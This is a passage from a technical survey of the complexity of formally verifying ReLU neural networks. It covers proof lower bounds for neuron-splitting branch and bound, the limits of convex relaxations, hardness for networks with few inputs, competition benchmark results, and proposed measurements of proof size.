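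The theorem still concerns the worst base network an adversary could choose, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. But the theorem does weaken the hope that generic weights alone make exact verification easy.

### Lower bounds on proofs

Researchers can't yet prove that every proof format has long proofs for some safe networks, since that would show that NP differs from coNP. They can prove it for particular methods. An example adapted from integer programming shows how such an argument works for neuron splitting. Take n inputs between 0 and 1 and the margin

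m(x) = |x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2| + Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

A ReLU network can compute m(x) with one unstable neuron per input, as in the SAT construction, and two more for the absolute value. A counterexample needs m(x) ≤ 0, so every input must be 0 or 1 and the inputs must sum to n/2. If n is odd, n/2 is not a whole number, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

The linear relaxation doesn't capture this. An input whose neuron the verifier has not yet split can take any value without penalty, so the remaining inputs can usually still bring the sum to n/2. The verifier can close a case only after setting more than half of the inputs to the same value. For n = 21, there are 705,432 such cases. If n is even, a search that follows one branch to its end finds a counterexample after at most n splits.

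| Inputs | Verdict | Cases that branch and bound examines |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | falsified | at most 41 |
| 21 | verified | at least 1,410,863 |
| 100 | falsified | at most 201 |
| 101 | verified | at least 8 × 10²⁹ |

The gap in solve time between the verdicts is very large, yet a short argument proves the property for every odd n. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 changes the sum by at most Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ). The rounded sum is at least ½ away from n/2, so m(x) ≥ ½. The long proofs come from combining neuron splitting with this relaxation. A verifier that can use the constraint that the inputs are whole numbers could finish almost at once.

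Integer programmers call that kind of deduction a Chvátal–Gomory cut. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (2023) shows that cuts don't always help. It considers branch and bound that can split on any linear condition with whole-number coefficients, which covers ordinary splitting combined with these cuts. For one family of integer programs, the search tree has at least about 2^(L^(1/12)) nodes, where L is the program's length in bits. The bound doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

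The result is about integer programs, but it also applies to networks built like the SAT example. In these networks, each useful split sets a variable to 0 or 1, and the relaxed clause neurons give the same inequalities as the formula's integer program. A proof by neuron splitting with this relaxation is therefore also a branch-and-bound tree for the formula. The 2023 paper shows that these trees are also large, with high probability, for random formulas with n variables and about log n literals per clause.

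These bounds are too weak to explain anything at competition scale. For a program of a trillion bits, L^(1/12) is only 10, so the lower bound is about 1,000 nodes, ignoring constants. The bounds also don't establish how large proofs must be for trained networks.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies the relaxations themselves. Its simplest example is a network with two inputs and a first layer with two outputs, u₁ and u₂. The layer's possible outputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on this shape. A convex relaxation must include every point between two points it contains, so it includes (1, 1), the midpoint of the spike ends, where the function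 is 0. A relaxation that treats the layers one by one therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it captures each layer as precisely as a convex set can.

Splitting the inputs removes the error, and the number of pieces needed depends on the relaxation. On a network that computes the largest of d inputs, Mao and colleagues find that branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations takes 2^(d−1) cases (512 for ten inputs), while a relaxation that considers several neurons together needs no split. They also prove that adding a polynomial number of suitable neurons to a network, without changing its function, lets a layer-by-layer relaxation give exact bounds. ReluSplitter does the reverse, adding neurons to make proofs harder. These results don't contradict coNP-hardness, because finding the right neurons or computing the more precise relaxation may itself take exponential time.

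### Networks with few inputs

The reductions from 3-SAT need one input per variable, so they don't show that networks with five inputs are hard to verify. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) treats the number of inputs as a separate quantity.

They start with an exact method that lists every region of the input space on which the network is linear. Each neuron in the first hidden layer cuts the space along a flat boundary, and the neuron is on at one side and off at the other. With d inputs, n cuts create at most about nᵈ regions. Each neuron in the next layer is linear within a region, so its boundary cuts the region again. The method solves a linear program on each final region to see whether the property fails there. With h hidden layers, the time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the problem.

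For an ACAS Xu network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the limit n^(hd) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Counting exactly how many regions 50 cuts can create in five dimensions gives 2.4 million per layer, which lowers the limit to about 2 × 10³⁸. Both numbers are far smaller than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns of 300 neurons, but still far too large to enumerate. Yet α,β-CROWN typically proved an ACAS Xu property in under two seconds. A single bound can rule out a violation in a huge number of regions at once, so the verifier never lists most of them.

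If the number of inputs and layers is fixed and only the width grows, solving a linear program for each region takes time polynomial in the width. The list of regions with their solved linear programs is then also a proof of polynomial length. For networks shaped like ACAS Xu, both verdicts therefore have certificates of polynomial length, and the distinction between NP and coNP gives no reason to expect the gap that the tools still show.

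A polynomial with exponent 30 isn't practical, so Froese and colleagues ask whether the exponent of n has to grow with the number of inputs, d. For five inputs and 1,000 neurons in one layer, a method that took 2ᵈ · n² steps would need 32 million steps, while one that took nᵈ steps would need 10¹⁵. They show that no method can keep the exponent of n fixed, even for one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture about parameterised problems is false.

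The proof translates a graph problem into a question about a network's maximum output. The problem is to decide whether a graph whose nodes have k colours contains k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. Froese and colleagues build a network with k inputs and one hidden layer whose maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a group exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. With five colours, the network has five inputs, and its maximum is 15 if the group exists and at most 14 otherwise. If each colour has 50 nodes, there are 312.5 million possible groups. They also show that the region-listing method is essentially optimal under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables.

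Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers can grow. Depth can make up for having few inputs because repeated layers can create many linear pieces. For example, as x goes from 0 to 1, ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it ten times in a row creates 1,024 linear pieces with only 20 neurons.

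Some special architectures are easier to verify. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives methods that verify shallow networks and two-level lattice networks in time polynomial in the number of neurons, if everything else stays fixed. The competition's TLL benchmark consists of such lattice networks, and several general-purpose tools solved all of it.

The 2026 results only partly follow the number of inputs. The table shows how many instances α,β-CROWN left open:

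| Benchmark | Inputs | Open instances |
|---|---|---|
| TLL | 2 | 0 of 32 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 0 of 60 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 0 of 186 |
| cGAN | 5 | 1 of 21 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 0 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 40 of 200 |
| ViT | 3,072 | 77 of 200 |
| MalBeWare | about 4,000 | 0 of 150 |
| VGGNet16 | about 150,000 | 0 of 18 |

Benchmarks with few inputs are almost completely solved, but so are MalBeWare and VGGNet16, which have many. The theory concerns only the inputs that the specification allows to vary, and in some VGGNet16 instances that is a single pixel. Even an instance with thousands of varying inputs can be easy if the verifier's first bound proves the property.

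### Three readings of the gap

The gap is not evidence that NP differs from coNP, because the tools are particular programs that would produce the same times whether or not the classes are equal. If NP and coNP were equal, short proofs would exist for every safe network, but today's verifiers might not find them. If the classes differ, the gap can still disappear or reverse, as it does on SoundnessBench. The gap also appears on ACAS Xu, where the theory for a fixed number of inputs and layers gives no reason for it.

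The gap could instead be due to today's algorithms. Comparing tools on the same instances tests this, because differences between the tools can't come from the instances. On ACAS Xu, the ratio of proof time to counterexample time ranged from below 1 for PyRAT to 40 for Bright, so much of the measured gap depends on the program. Progress has also been fast. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that earlier dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example a single hidden layer with 10 to 20 neurons.

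This reading is limited because most of the strong tools combine linear relaxations with splitting, so they may share that method's weaknesses. Any tool that relied on this method alone would be slow on the example with 21 inputs, and comparing such tools with each other wouldn't reveal the shorter proof.

The remaining explanation is that the gap reflects which instances people pose. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) reports that properties that are true or false by a large margin are easy to settle, while those with small margins are significantly harder. A benchmark whose false properties fail by large margins and whose true properties hold by small ones will therefore show a large gap, and the opposite mixture may show none. Proposers shift this mixture when they filter instances and choose the perturbation size relative to the robustness radius.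 However, the hard networks in Soltanalian's construction have a margin of at least 5% of the largest possible output, so a seemingly large margin doesn't guarantee an easy instance.

The evidence supports both the second and third of these explanations, which are compatible. A proof takes a long time if the instance has no easy proof of the kind the tool can find.

### Measurements that would bear on the theory

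The size of the shortest known proof is closer to what the theory describes than any solve time. To measure it, researchers could run several proof-producing verifiers on a family of safe networks with a growing number of unstable neurons, shorten the proofs, and keep the shortest one for each network.

Isac and colleagues note that the same instance may have many proof trees, so one tool's proof gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest. Their ACAS Xu proofs all come from networks of one size, so they can't show how proof length grows with network size. Counting only leaves could also mislead. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* notes that verifiers commonly do little splitting and deduce tighter bounds instead, which moves part of the proof from the leaves into the lemmas. The total number of stored values would be a better measure of proof length.

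The range of sizes has to be wide to distinguish polynomial from exponential growth. Suppose one kind of proof grows like u³ and another like 2^(u/10), where u is the number of unstable neurons. From 50 to 100 neurons, the first grows by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of 32, a difference that variation between instances could hide. From 100 to 200 neurons, the first again grows by a factor of 8, but the second grows by a factor of 1,024.

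Steady exponential growth would suggest that current proof methods are inefficient on that family, but short proofs might still exist in a better format. Polynomial growth would show that the family is easier than the worst case. Neither result could decide whether NP equals coNP, which requires a theorem about all possible proof formats and all instances.

A similar experiment could test the results for few inputs. Researchers could train networks for the ACAS Xu task with 25, 50, 100 and 200 neurons per layer and count the cases a verifier needs to check for the same properties. The theoretical limit on that count, n³⁰, grows about a billionfold each time the width n doubles. If the measured count only doubled or tripled, ordinary trained networks would be very far from the worst case.

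Soltanalian's theorem leaves open whether slow instances are hard because of details of their particular networks. Adding random noise to trained weights would address this question. If an instance that takes hours becomes easy after a change of 0.0005 in every weight, while its verdict stays the same, its difficulty depended on those details. If most slow instances stay slow, their difficulty is more robust.

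The competition publishes verdicts and times but not the number of cases or the proof sizes. If the organisers go ahead with compulsory proofs for "unsat" answers, they would also collect much of the data for the first of these experiments.
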